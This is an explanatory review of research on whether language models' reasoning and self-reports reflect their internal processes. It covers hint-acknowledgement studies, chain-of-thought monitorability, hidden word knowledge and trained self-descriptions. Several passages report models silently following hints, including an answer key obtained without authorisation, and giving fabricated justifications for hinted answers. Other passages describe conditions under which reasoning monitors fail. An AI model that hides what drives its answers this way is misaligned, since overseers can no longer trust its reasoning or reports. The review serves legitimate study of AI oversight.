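| Unauthorised access to the answer key revealed this option | 79.4% | 88.4% |

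Models acknowledged the professor's opinion at the second-lowest rate by one method and the highest by the other. A keyword search counts any reasoning that says what the professor believes, even if the model then argues for the answer on other grounds. The results fit Nisbett and Wilson's theory poorly. Having given an answer before is a very plausible reason for giving it again, but models acknowledged that hint least often, according to the main judge.

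DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness rate was 74.8% with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge. Three studies have therefore reported rates of 39%, 59% and about 75% for models called DeepSeek-R1. Young attributes the difference from Chen and colleagues' figure to more explicit hints, a broader standard for what counts as acknowledgement, and possible updates to the model. Comparisons between studies mean little because a faithfulness rate depends on the hints and the judge as well as the model.

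Some switches may also happen by chance. On a hard question, almost any change to the prompt can change the answer, and a model that switches at random from the right option to one of three wrong ones will choose the hinted one a third of the time. The test would count this as following the hint without mentioning it. Researchers can correct for this by measuring how often the model chooses that option without a hint.

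How often a model admits using a hint also depends on where and how the hint appears. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) tested 15 models in cases where they tailored an answer to someone's preference. All 15 admitted this less often when the prompt only implied the preference than when it stated it, and less often when the preference came from a tool's output than when it came from the user. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning even on standard benchmark questions with no inserted hints, although models trained to reason did better there as well.

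### When a model needs its written reasoning

A model can follow a hint such as "the answer is C" without working anything out, so it doesn't need to mention the hint in its reasoning. But Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that if following a hint takes more computation than the network can do in a single pass, the model has to write down intermediate steps and read them back. Its reasoning should then reveal what it is doing.

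METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this idea in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). It used difficult mathematics questions whose whole-number answers were hard to guess, and kept only those that a model got wrong in all ten attempts without a clue. Some of the 131 clues gave the answer outright. Others took work to use, such as an email containing a brainteaser and an instruction to add 4 to the solution. In 21,272 runs, the clue was too hard to use without written reasoning. METR found only three of these runs in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

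This is strong evidence that a model reveals its calculation when it needs to write something down, but that need doesn't make the model truthful about why it is doing the calculation. METR counted reasoning as faithful if it met either condition. In its example, the clue is "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". If a model writes that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2, and then adds 7, its reasoning counts as faithful because the whole calculation is there, even though the story about the dream is false. Models did not reliably meet the stricter standard, which requires them to acknowledge the clue, even when the clue was complex.

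Someone monitoring a model may need only the calculation to tell whether it used a clue. METR gave a second model the question and the reasoning, but not the clue, and asked whether the first model had used one. The second model detected 99.3% of the runs with clues and correctly cleared 96.2% of those without. However, METR had used an unusual prompt to make models rely on the clues, and acknowledges that the prompt could also have made them mention the clues more often.

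*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) repeated Emmons and colleagues' experiment on 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. It measured how often a model chose the hinted option without acknowledging the hint, and subtracted how often the model chose that option with no hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points and was highest for GPT-5.5. For hints that required computation, it was close to zero for most models and 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many of the harder hints, but almost always acknowledged them.

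These results are consistent with Emmons and colleagues' explanation. But Dhoot and colleagues point out that a model might ignore a hard hint either because it can't work the hint out or because it is less willing to use the hint once it has to reason about it openly.

They also measured how much written reasoning helped models solve five kinds of puzzle that could serve as hints. For multiplying large numbers, it raised Claude Opus 4.8's accuracy by at most 12 percentage points, but GPT-5.5's by 44 to 56. So one model may need written reasoning to use a hint that another can use without it. But models mostly wrote about the hints even when they could have solved them silently, so need can't fully explain why they do it. Dhoot and colleagues suspect that training has made this a habit, in which case further training could remove it.

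*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) disputes, as its title indicates, the reassuring conclusion that monitoring is reliable when a model needs its written reasoning. One possible reason for failure is that a model may need to reason in writing about the question but not about the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) tests this with questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard benchmark on which written reasoning improves accuracy a lot. The hint is a pattern in the positions of the right answers to earlier example questions. The difficulty of the question doesn't force a model to write about that pattern.

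### What an unmentioned hint shows

If a hint reliably changes a model's answer and the reasoning never mentions it, the reasoning has left out a cause. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the reasoning may be incomplete without being unfaithful. Any short explanation of a large computation has to leave things out, and what it includes may still be true.

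They tested this on three small models. In one experiment, they took reasoning that had failed the hint test and replaced all of it with three dots. For one Llama model given a professor's opinion, this changed 20–40% of the answers, so in those cases the reasoning had affected the answer even though it omitted the hint. For the other two models, it generally changed less than 20%.

In another experiment, they generated many responses to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k responses would acknowledge the hint. If c of n responses acknowledge it, that chance is

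1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. For Google's Gemma and the professor's opinion, it reached almost 90% with 16 responses. Zaman and Srivastava take such increases as a sign that the reasoning was merely incomplete. But a model that acknowledged the hint in only 13% of its responses would also reach 89%, because 1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89. The increase shows that the model sometimes mentions the hint, and says little about why it usually doesn't. For hints in metadata or in visual marks, extra responses hardly helped.

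A hint can influence a model's answer through reasoning that never mentions the hint. Lindsey and colleagues traced an example inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly, and multiply it by 5. The user claimed to have worked out by hand that the final answer was 4. The model divided 4 by 5 and gave the result, 0.8, as the cosine. Suppressing the features for the user's 4 or for dividing by 5 made the model less likely to give 0.8, and when the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's reasoning changed to match. On a problem it could do, finding the square root of 0.64, the model reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

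Replacing the cosine reasoning with dots might well change the final answer, since the model multiplies the number it has written down. The reasoning would then pass that test of faithfulness, even though it misrepresents where the number came from. Leaving out the number's true source is worse than ordinary brevity, because a reader would take 0.8 as independent support for the user's answer.

Training can encourage this. Dhoot and colleagues tested an open model, OLMo-3, at successive stages of training. It followed hints most often after learning to imitate example responses, but its responses were also most open about it at that stage. They often included the right answer, the conflict with the hint and an admission that the model was giving in. After the next stage, which trained it on preferences between responses, the model followed fewer hints, but when it did follow one, it tended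 to construct an argument for the hinted answer and present it as its own.

Acknowledging a hint is also limited evidence. A model can mention a hint in its reasoning without relying on it, and *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites work by Boppana and colleagues showing that models may continue to write long after settling on an answer. Even when a model correctly reports that the hint determined its answer, the report may not come from information about its own processing, because anyone who read the prompt could guess that the hint mattered. To apply Nisbett and Wilson's standard, researchers could show another model the question, the hint and the answer, and check whether it identifies the cause as accurately as the first model.

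The hint test also detects only causes that a researcher can add to the prompt. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 uses every digit in the question, so it omits nothing that such a test could detect. The explanation is wrong about the steps between the question and the answer, which the researchers found only by tracing and altering the network's activations.

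## Words a model recognises but cannot produce

Claude 3.5 Haiku described a step that its network had apparently not taken. A model may also make the opposite error, giving a wrong answer or reporting that it doesn't know when its network contains the right answer. Similarly, people with a word on the tip of their tongue can't say it, but they can often guess its first letter and would recognise it at once. Psychologists distinguish what is *available*, or stored in memory, from what is *accessible*, or retrievable when asked. *Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a word can be available to a language model without being accessible.

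### Earlier evidence of hidden knowledge

By 2023, several groups had found that probes could separate true statements from false ones, even when models gave wrong answers. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, point out that recognising a wrong answer doesn't require knowing the right one. They therefore measured how well a model ranked right answers above wrong ones:

knowledge score = pairs ranked correctly / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer.

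One score came from the model's output probabilities, and another came from a probe that scored each answer using the model's activations. One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name "B58" with a BMW engine. Pairing each of the two right answers with each of the four wrong ones gave eight pairs. Gemma 2 9B's output probabilities ranked the right answer higher in three pairs, and the probe did so in all eight. The probe's top answer was "Volvo Buses", which Gemma never produced in 1,000 attempts.

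Across three models, the probe's score was on average 40% higher than the best score based on outputs. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one although the model had never produced it. But a probe shows only that information can be decoded, so the model may not be able to use it.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, relied on behaviour instead, counting a fact as encoded if a model could supply it when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts, but failed to recall 26–34% of the facts directly, which required answering four questions correctly without the passage. When allowed to reason before answering, models trained to do so recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that they had failed to recall directly. Calderon and colleagues suggest that hidden knowledge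 may simply be knowledge that a model can recall only in the right context. Single words are well suited to testing this, because an experimenter can reveal part of a word and see whether the model produces the rest.

### Failing to name "unilateralism"

Xia and colleagues collected 2,406 definitions, 1,503 of English words and 903 of Chinese ones, and had a model reword them so that no prompt matched a dictionary entry. Six older open models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families then had to name each word from its reworded definition. A word counted as a failure only if the model's most likely answer and 20 randomly sampled answers were all wrong.

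When asked for the word defined as the belief that countries should conduct their foreign relations without consulting others, Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" all 21 times. But it picked "unilateralism" from four options, whatever their order. When the prompt added that the word begins with "u", the model produced "unilateralism" in all 20 samples. It did so in none of 20 new samples without the hint, and in none with a wrong letter. After the experimenters rejected "isolationism" and asked about the word they meant, the model replied that it did not know that word.

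This example is unusually clear, but failures were common. The models failed on 15–29% of the English words and 57–72% of the Chinese words, which came from a harder set. Xia and colleagues counted a failed word as recognised if the model chose it in at least three of four orderings of the options, and as unrecognised if it did so at most once. Among the failed words, recognised ones outnumbered unrecognised ones by 11.2 to 1 in English and 4.9 to 1 in Chinese.

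### What the recognition test can show

Someone who had never seen the word "unilateralism" might still choose it over three worse options by working out its meaning from its parts or eliminating the others. To measure how often models might choose a word this way, Xia and colleagues replaced the right word with a decoy, the wrong word that best fitted the definition. Models consistently chose the decoy for 28–41% of items. When the right word was available, they chose it 48–61 percentage points more often than they had chosen the decoy. Since the right word also fits the definition better, some of that difference could come from inference too.

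An attempt to make the test harder supports this suspicion. Xia and colleagues added 500 rare words, such as "dittany" and "tenesmus", hoping to find more words that the models did not recognise. But the share of failed words that models chose in all four orderings rose from 84% to 93.5%. The wrong options for rare words came from more distant subjects, so the models could eliminate them more easily.

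Two stricter versions of the test reduced the ratios. When all the wrong options closely matched the definition, recognised failures outnumbered unrecognised ones by 5.7 to 1 in English and 3.2 to 1 in Chinese. When four of the models also had to define the word correctly, the ratios fell to 3.9 and 1.7. Easy options therefore don't explain the whole result, but a model might also infer a definition from a word's parts.

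### The first-letter test

The main experiment therefore offered no options. After a failure, Xia and colleagues gave the model the first letter of the English word, or the first character of the Chinese one, and took 20 more samples. They compared this with a *matched retry*, 20 new samples from the original prompt, because some failures happen by chance. If a model produces a word with probability p, the chance that 20 samples all miss it is (1 − p)²⁰, which is 12% when p is 0.1.

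The table shows how often the word in question appeared at least once. The last three rows come from four of the models and a smaller set of items:

| Prompt after a failure | Explanation it tests | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint (matched retry) | More attempts would have been enough | 11.2% | 4.5% |
| Right first letter or character | The word was available | 61.6% | 34.3% |
| Wrong first letter or character | Any hint would help | 4.8% | 1.3% |
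| First letter or character of an invented word | The model builds words from the hint and the definition | 0% | 0–0.3% |
| First letter or character of a decoy | The hint brings out any roughly suitable word | 14–21% | 11–29% |
| Right first letter or character, same items as the decoys | Comparison for the decoys | 53–73% | 20–46% |

In English, a hint giving the right letter raised production by 50.3 percentage points over the retry, and in Chinese, the right character raised it by 29.8 points. Production rose in every model and both languages. A wrong letter lowered production, probably because a model that follows the hint has to rule out the right word.

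The invented words are a weaker control than their zeros suggest. Nobody could guess a particular invented word from its first letter, so even a model that did build words from parts would rarely produce the one the experimenters chose. The decoys are more informative because they are real words.

The letter does not seem to help mainly by showing which of several fitting words the experimenters want. If it did, it should have helped much more with ambiguous definitions. Three annotators judged by hand that only 330 of 640 English definitions picked out a single word, and the letter raised production by 50.5 points for those words and by 50.1 points for the rest.

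When given the letter, models also produced 49% of the English words they had failed to recognise, compared with 63% of those they had recognised. So if a model can neither name nor recognise a word, that is poor evidence that the word is missing.

Xia and colleagues ran the same test on 300 facts about capital cities, chemical elements and products of two-digit numbers. The hint led models to produce only 2% of the answers they had recognised but not produced. Xia and colleagues conclude that the effect is specific to words. However, all four models failed on almost the same number of facts (96–101), although the largest had about ten times as many parameters as the smallest. This suggests that something about the questions or the scoring caused many of these failures, in which case a hint could not have helped.

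### A stored word or a narrower search

A crossword solver who gets a word after seeing its first letter must already have known the word, but may not have had it in mind before seeing the letter. Similarly, giving the models the first letter might strengthen a representation of "unilateralism" that was already active but too weak to determine the answer, or it might start a new search for a word that begins with "u" and fits the definition.

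Most of the controls can't separate these explanations. A search restricted to real words would also fail to find invented ones, and a search under the wrong letter would miss the right word. Xia and colleagues compared right words with decoys judged to fit their definitions about equally well. In English, giving a word's first letter elicited 61.8% of the right words and 32.9% of the decoys. A search based only on fit should have found both about equally often. But the comparison used only 44 definitions, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 8 to 48 points. The right words may also be easier for a search to find because they are more common, or because they appear more often alongside the definition's words in training texts.

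If the letter helps by narrowing a search, it should help most when few words begin with it. Given the letter, the model produced 65% of words with the rarest initial letters and 56% of words with the most common. This difference fits the search explanation, but it is small and statistically uncertain.

Both explanations require the network to have stored the word and enough about its meaning to connect it with the definition. That refutes the model's statement that it did not know "unilateralism", but doesn't show that the activations during the failed attempt represented the word. To find out, researchers could look for a representation of the word in those activations before giving the hint, then remove it and check whether the hint still worked.

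### Why Chinese is a boundary case

A first character usually reveals more of a Chinese word than a first letter does of an English one, yet it helped less. There was also almost no preference for the right word in Chinese when the decoys were equally suitable (32.0% against 30.8%). The harshest scoring counted a word as unrecognised if the model failed either of the stricter tests or gave an ambiguous result. Under that scoring, failures on unrecognised words outnumbered failures on recognised words in Chinese, but in English failures on recognised words were still 1.7 times as common.

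The Chinese test took its definitions from a Taiwanese dictionary but some of its word frequencies from mainland film subtitles, so some words may have been rarer for the models than those frequencies indicate. Llama 3.1 8B gave acceptable definitions of only 78% of the Chinese words it could produce, so requiring a definition excluded some words it knew. The retry comparison still shows that Chinese words can be available without being accessible, but the evidence against a search is much weaker than in English.

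### Self-reports and signals computed from the model

Xia and colleagues also let the models answer "TOT" (for "tip of the tongue") if they knew the word but could not retrieve it, or "DK" if they did not know it. Asked for the word's first letter in a new conversation, a model that could produce "adventure" answered "E", apparently because the definition also suggested "escapade". The experimenters therefore asked again immediately after rejecting the model's wrong answer, to make clear which word they meant.

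The reports did not separate recognised failures from unrecognised ones: the odds of a "TOT" report were 1.06 times as high for recognised failures (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.50). How often a model reported "TOT" depended mainly on which model it was and how it was asked. In new conversations about the English words, Gemma 3 27B reported it 4 times and Mistral 7B 1,468 times. Llama 3.1 70B reported it 10 times in new conversations, but for 78% of its recognised failures when asked after a rejected answer.

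This is evidence against trusting the reports, but recognition is an imperfect standard, since the model also produced many words it hadn't recognised when given their first letter. A better standard would be whether a "TOT" report predicts that the first letter will help the model produce the word.

Signals computed from the models were more useful for predicting whether they would name a word at all. These are the AUROC scores:

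| Signal | Failed or successful naming | Recognised or unrecognised failure |
|---|---|---|
| Variety among the 20 sampled answers | 0.73–0.81 | 0.46–0.66 |
| Probability the model gives to its own answer being correct | 0.72–0.84 | 0.47–0.61 |
| Probe on activations before the answer | 0.58–0.72 | 0.49–0.62 |
| Confidence stated as a number | 0.50–0.59 | 0.48–0.56 |

None of these signals reliably separated the two kinds of failure. The average failure rate of the other five models on the same word was a much better predictor (0.86–0.93) than the probe, so the probe's success does not show that a model has special information about itself. The probe may mostly detect that a word is difficult.

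### Separate directions for knowing and saying

If a network can contain information that its reports omit, researchers might find one direction in its activations for the correct answer and another for the answer the network gives. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained one probe to predict the correct option and another to predict the option the model chose. On TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, the first probe was right about 20 percentage points more often than the models. On most tests of factual knowledge, the gap was close to zero.

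They then edited the activations so that the second probe's output matched the first's, which raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5%. This gain is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it seems, because the edit writes the first probe's answer into the network. If that probe had learned a quirk of the test, such as a tendency for cautious options to be right, the edit would also raise accuracy.

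In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells*, Xiros, Zoumpoulidi and Paraskevopoulos (2026) applied the idea to mathematics problems, some of which were unsolvable because they lacked information or contained contradictions. One problem was to count the licence plates with two different letters that must also be the same. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1,170, although a probe on its activations classified the problem as unsolvable.

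Across seven models, probes for whether a problem was solvable scored 0.66 to 0.87 (AUROC), and probes for whether the response treated it as solvable scored 0.83 to 0.94. The cosine between the two probes' directions was 0.26 to 0.65, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Xiros and colleagues conclude that the models represent knowing and saying separately.

A cosine below 1 is poor evidence for that conclusion, because two directions can separate the same two groups and still be nearly at right angles. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) found two directions in Gemma 2 2B that each separated questions about real things from questions about invented ones almost perfectly, but had a cosine of only 0.11 with each other.

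Xiros and colleagues also told the models that a problem was very likely unsolvable. In 27–55% of cases, this changed the "saying" probe's verdict but not the "knowing" probe's, and in 8–13% it did the reverse. But the "knowing" probe was trained on the correct label for each problem, which didn't depend on the prompt. Training therefore pushed its verdict to stay the same across such prompts, even if the model's own assessment changed.

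In Qwen3-4B, adding the directions to the activations made the model call more unsolvable problems unsolvable, but at high strengths it also called 60–80% of solvable problems unsolvable, up from about 1%. Xiros and colleagues largely prevented this by adding the directions only where the "knowing" probe classified a problem as unsolvable, so much of the decision then depended on the probe. With that restriction, combining the directions worked best in Qwen3-4B, while the "knowing" direction alone worked best in the larger Qwen3-30B. In Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B, neither direction changed how often the model called a problem unsolvable, although the probes confirmed that the activations had moved. For those two models, there is evidence that solvability can be decoded from the activations, but not that the models use the decoded direction to produce their answers.

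## Decision weights trained into a model and then reported by it

When a model answered "TOT", nobody could be sure it was right, because the recognition test was an imperfect guide to which words the model had stored. Experimenters can check a report more reliably if they create the property being reported. They can train a model to choose in a particular way, without ever describing it in words, and then ask the model how it chooses.

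### Random preferences for a hundred characters

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth chose between apartments, Thor between refrigerators, and so on. A character's two options always differed in the same five attributes, and each attribute had a random weight between −100 and 100. The character preferred the option with the higher score,

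score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₅x₅,

where w₁ to w₅ are the weights and x₁ to x₅ are the option's attributes, rescaled to a common range.

Suppose, with invented numbers and only two attributes, that Macbeth gives floor area a weight of 80 and ceiling height a weight of −60. An apartment with values of 0.9 for floor area and 0.8 for ceiling height scores 72 − 48 = 24, and one with values of 0.6 and 0.1 scores 48 − 6 = 42. Macbeth chooses the second, which is smaller but has the low ceiling he likes. The models' training data included 50 such choices for each character but none of the weights.

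Plunkett and colleagues then had each model make 5,000 new choices and used logistic regression to estimate how heavily it weighted each attribute. These learned weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, the researchers showed each model two options and asked how heavily it was weighting each attribute, without letting it say which option it would choose. The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

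The models couldn't have inferred the weights from their own choices, because they never saw those choices when they reported. They couldn't have guessed the weights from common sense either, because Macbeth, for example, was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. Before this training, the models' answers to the same questions had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the weights they later learned.

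The correlations don't show that the models represented the sizes of the weights. A model that represented only the sign of each weight, and reported 100 or −100 accordingly, would produce a correlation of about 0.87 on uniformly random weights. It could produce a correlation of 0.54 by getting about four-fifths of the signs right.

Training in self-report improved the results. Plunkett and colleagues trained the models to state the correct weights for half of the characters, tested them on the other half, and then swapped the halves. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. For 100 new characters, about whom the models had only their ordinary assumptions, the same training raised the correlations from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This second gain is weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because an outsider could probably guess much of what a model assumes about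 the preferences of a character such as Jean Valjean, and the experiment did not compare the models' reports with an outsider's guesses.

### A trained taste for risk

Jan Betley and colleagues had used the same approach earlier in 2025 for broader tendencies. They trained models to take the riskier of two options, without labelling either as risky. Lindsey recounts that when one such model was asked how it would describe its approach to choosing between lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking". Models trained to write insecure code also described their code as insecure.

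In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied what such training changes inside a model. They trained Gemma 3 12B with an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that leaves the original weights unchanged. The adapter shifted the model's activations almost entirely along one direction, whether the model was reading about lotteries or the Battle of Trafalgar. A single vector, trained from scratch and added to the activations, also produced both the risky choices and the matching self-description. When Wang and colleagues trained a model to be careful instead, the words closest to the adapter's direction included "cautious" and terms for reduction in several languages.

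Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, extended this to insecure code and to a game in which the model tries to make the user say a secret word. They measured how often a model's answers correctly described what training had taught it:

| Trained tendency | Adapter on all layers | Smallest possible adapter, one layer | Single vector |
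|---|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Making the user say "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Making the user say "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |

The vectors for risk and for insecure code were close to perpendicular, and adding either one to the model produced correct self-descriptions on the other task at most 22% of the time. These results showed no sign of a general direction for self-knowledge.

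It is unclear how much these answers have to do with the model itself. In one test question, the model must say in one word whether it prefers risk or safety. A vector that made the word "risk" more likely in any answer would pass this test. Researchers could check for this by asking the model which of the two a famously cautious investor prefers. If the vector changed that answer to "risk" as well, the original answer would be weak evidence that the model was describing itself.

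### Causal bypassing

Lindsey interprets Betley and colleagues' result as requiring privileged access. But they wrote that the model might be introspecting when it answered, or that the choices and the descriptions might be "two different effects of the same training data".

Morris and Plunkett (2025) call this second possibility *causal bypassing* in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*. An experimenter who trains a disposition into a model hopes that the training creates the disposition and the disposition produces the report. In causal bypassing, the training produces a true report by a route that avoids the disposition. For example, a model might learn to take risks and, separately, learn to call itself a risk-taker. Its report would look grounded in the disposition because training in a different disposition would change both, but changing the disposition alone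 would not change the report.

Morris and Plunkett compare this to a person who correctly says that a judgement of theirs came from a common mental shortcut, but says so because they have read a book about such shortcuts. A model's stored description of itself, such as "I am risk-seeking", may be wrong in an unfamiliar setting where the model behaves differently, while a report that depends on the disposition would change with it.

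Bypassing is plausible with the single vector. If the vector strengthens the concept of risk, it could push the model towards both the risky lottery and the word "risk" without either effect depending on the other. Song and colleagues suggest another route for insecure code. The original training data may already connect such code with descriptions of it as dangerous, so learning to write the code could also make the model more likely to produce those descriptions.

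No text connects Macbeth with low ceilings, so that second route can't explain accurate reports of the random weights. But Plunkett and colleagues accept that training on the choices might, as a side effect, have given the model a tendency to report the weights correctly. To rule out bypassing, an experimenter needs an intervention that changes the disposition and could not plausibly affect the report in any other way, and retraining a network changes far too much to qualify.

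### Predicting oneself better than an outsider can

Another way to test self-knowledge is to compare a model with an outside observer, as Nisbett and Wilson did with their readers and onlookers. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict properties of their own answers. For example, a model might be asked to continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" and, in a separate conversation, to predict the second letter of its answer. If it would answer "Togo", the correct prediction is "o". The models had to predict without writing out any reasoning.

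Untrained models were bad at this, so Binder and colleagues trained each one on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They then trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, and tested both on new kinds of prompt. If predictions came only from the training examples, the first model should have had no consistent advantage:

| What the models predicted | Model predicting itself | Outsider |
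|---|---|---|
| Properties of Llama 70B's short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| Properties of GPT-4o's short answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |
| Whether hints or follow-up questions would sway Llama 70B | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

The advantage in the first two rows held in both directions, so it can't be due to one model being more capable. More examples didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%. For GPT-3.5, the advantage was less than one percentage point.

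In a further test, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own behaviour and trained it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no new examples of self-prediction. This training also changed how it answered other prompts. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time, a result that a stored list of facts about the old model could not have produced.

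Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves: the network computes the answer it would give and then, in later layers, extracts its second letter. This would explain the failures as well as the successes. The models did no better than guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the name of a main character in a story. A network can compute one word in a single pass, but not a whole review or story.

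Simulation requires very little self-knowledge. A person asked for the last digit of their phone number recites the number silently and reports the final digit, without learning how they remember it. Similarly, a model could predict that it would choose the risky lottery by making the choice internally, without representing why it makes that choice.

### When the outsider is almost the same model

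GPT-4o and Llama 70B differ in their training data and design, so Llama may predict itself better simply because nothing else in the experiment resembles Llama. Song and colleagues avoided this problem in the grammar study that found no sign of privileged access, because some of their outsiders were near-twins of the model. They expressed a model's own preference between two sentences, S₁ and S₂, as a difference in log probability:

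direct preference = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

For every pair of models A and B, they correlated A's answers about the sentences with B's direct preferences. If A has privileged access, its answers should match its own direct preferences more closely than the similarity between A and B would predict.

On the 294 sentence pairs where the models disagreed enough for a difference to show, the correlations never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model. In a second experiment, models were asked which of two words better continued a text. They again showed no advantage in predicting themselves, whether the text was a Wikipedia article, recent news, grammatical nonsense or a random string of words.

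These results contradict Binder and colleagues' less directly than they seem to. A model that predicted its own behavior by simulating itself would pass Binder and colleagues' test but fail Song and colleagues', because a near-twin simulating itself would predict the first model almost as well. The questions also differed, and being asked whether a sentence is good English gives a model no particular reason to use its own probabilities, even if it could report them. Finally, Binder and colleagues' models needed training in self-prediction, which Song and colleagues' models didn't have.

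Later comparisons have had mixed results. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) found that models without special training predicted their own behaviour better than other models did (p = 0.021). But one of its four tasks was to guess a secret word from clues the model had written itself, which requires only that the model make the same associations both times. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own behaviour help others predict that behaviour more than explanations by outside models do, even when the outside models are stronger. But the outside models all came from different model families, so their explanations could have helped less because they were less similar to the model they were explaining.

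Two other papers found no advantage for models predicting their own behaviour. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect each model's behaviour, and each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), models used a record of their past behaviour to predict how often they would behave in certain ways. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.19 with the actual frequencies, compared with 0.28 for an outside model given the same record. The advantage seems most reliable for short answers, which a network can simulate in one pass, and much less reliable for general patterns of behaviour.

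### Labels that the input gives away

Some experimenters have tried to design tests that require self-knowledge by asking a model about its own activations. Li Ji-An and colleagues (2025) recorded a model's activations as it read short descriptions of actions, some of them unethical, and labelled each description 0 or 1 according to where the resulting activation lay along some direction. They then gave the model examples of labelled descriptions and asked it to label new ones. It often did so correctly, so it seemed able to read its own activations.

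Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) show in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the input alone was enough to predict labels taken from the main direction in which activations varied. They trained simple classifiers on only the vectors that represent the words before the network's first layer processes them, and these classifiers predicted the labels at least as well as Llama 3.1 8B did.

Singh and colleagues used another control for labels taken from a probe that detected unethical actions. They shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe, so that it picked out an arbitrary direction. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have been if the model had always given the more common label. This result is less informative than the one from the classifiers, because a model might be able to read only the directions it uses, just as people can report that they are hungry but not the activity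 of a random set of their neurons.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined a study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues on conflicting beliefs. For example, a model might have learned that the capital of France is Paris, while its prompt contains evidence for Rome. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured the strength of each answer inside the model, sorted the results into three groups, and asked the model to predict which group each answer fell into. Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time for the true answer and 42% for the false one. A classifier given only the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 57% and 50% of the time. Singh and colleagues suspect that the classifier relied on something as simple as how common the names are.

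These controls show that the models could have succeeded without reading their activations, but not that they did so. With fixed weights, a model's input completely determines its activations, so an observer with enough computing power and a copy of the network could always predict them. It is more useful to compare the model with an observer who has the input but not the network. Plunkett and colleagues' design suits this comparison because the decision weights are random, so the input gives such an observer no basis for predicting them.

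A report can depend on the wrong internal state even when the input doesn't help the model answer. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Tang and colleagues in which accurate reports of an internal signal relied on information that was merely correlated with it. Training on interventions, which break such correlations, reduced this reliance.

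### Stored, simulated or read

An accurate report of a disposition could therefore come from at least three sources, and each predicts something different:

| Source of the report | How the model arrives at it | What would be evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Stored self-knowledge | It recalls a description that training left behind | The report stays the same when only the disposition changes |
| Simulation | It works out what it would do and describes the result | The report fails for behaviour too long to compute in one pass |
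| Reading a present state | It uses the state that is driving its choice | Changing that state changes the report, and by no other route |

Binder and colleagues' results fit simulation best. Simulation explains reports of trained weights less easily, because simulating a single choice would not reveal five weights. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) describes a repeat of the trained-weights experiment on open models, whose internals the researchers could examine. A model can evidently have a preference for some time before it can state it. After 1,000 steps of training on choices, Qwen3-32B's learned weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its learned weights at only about 0.25. By step 3,000 these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report its weights.

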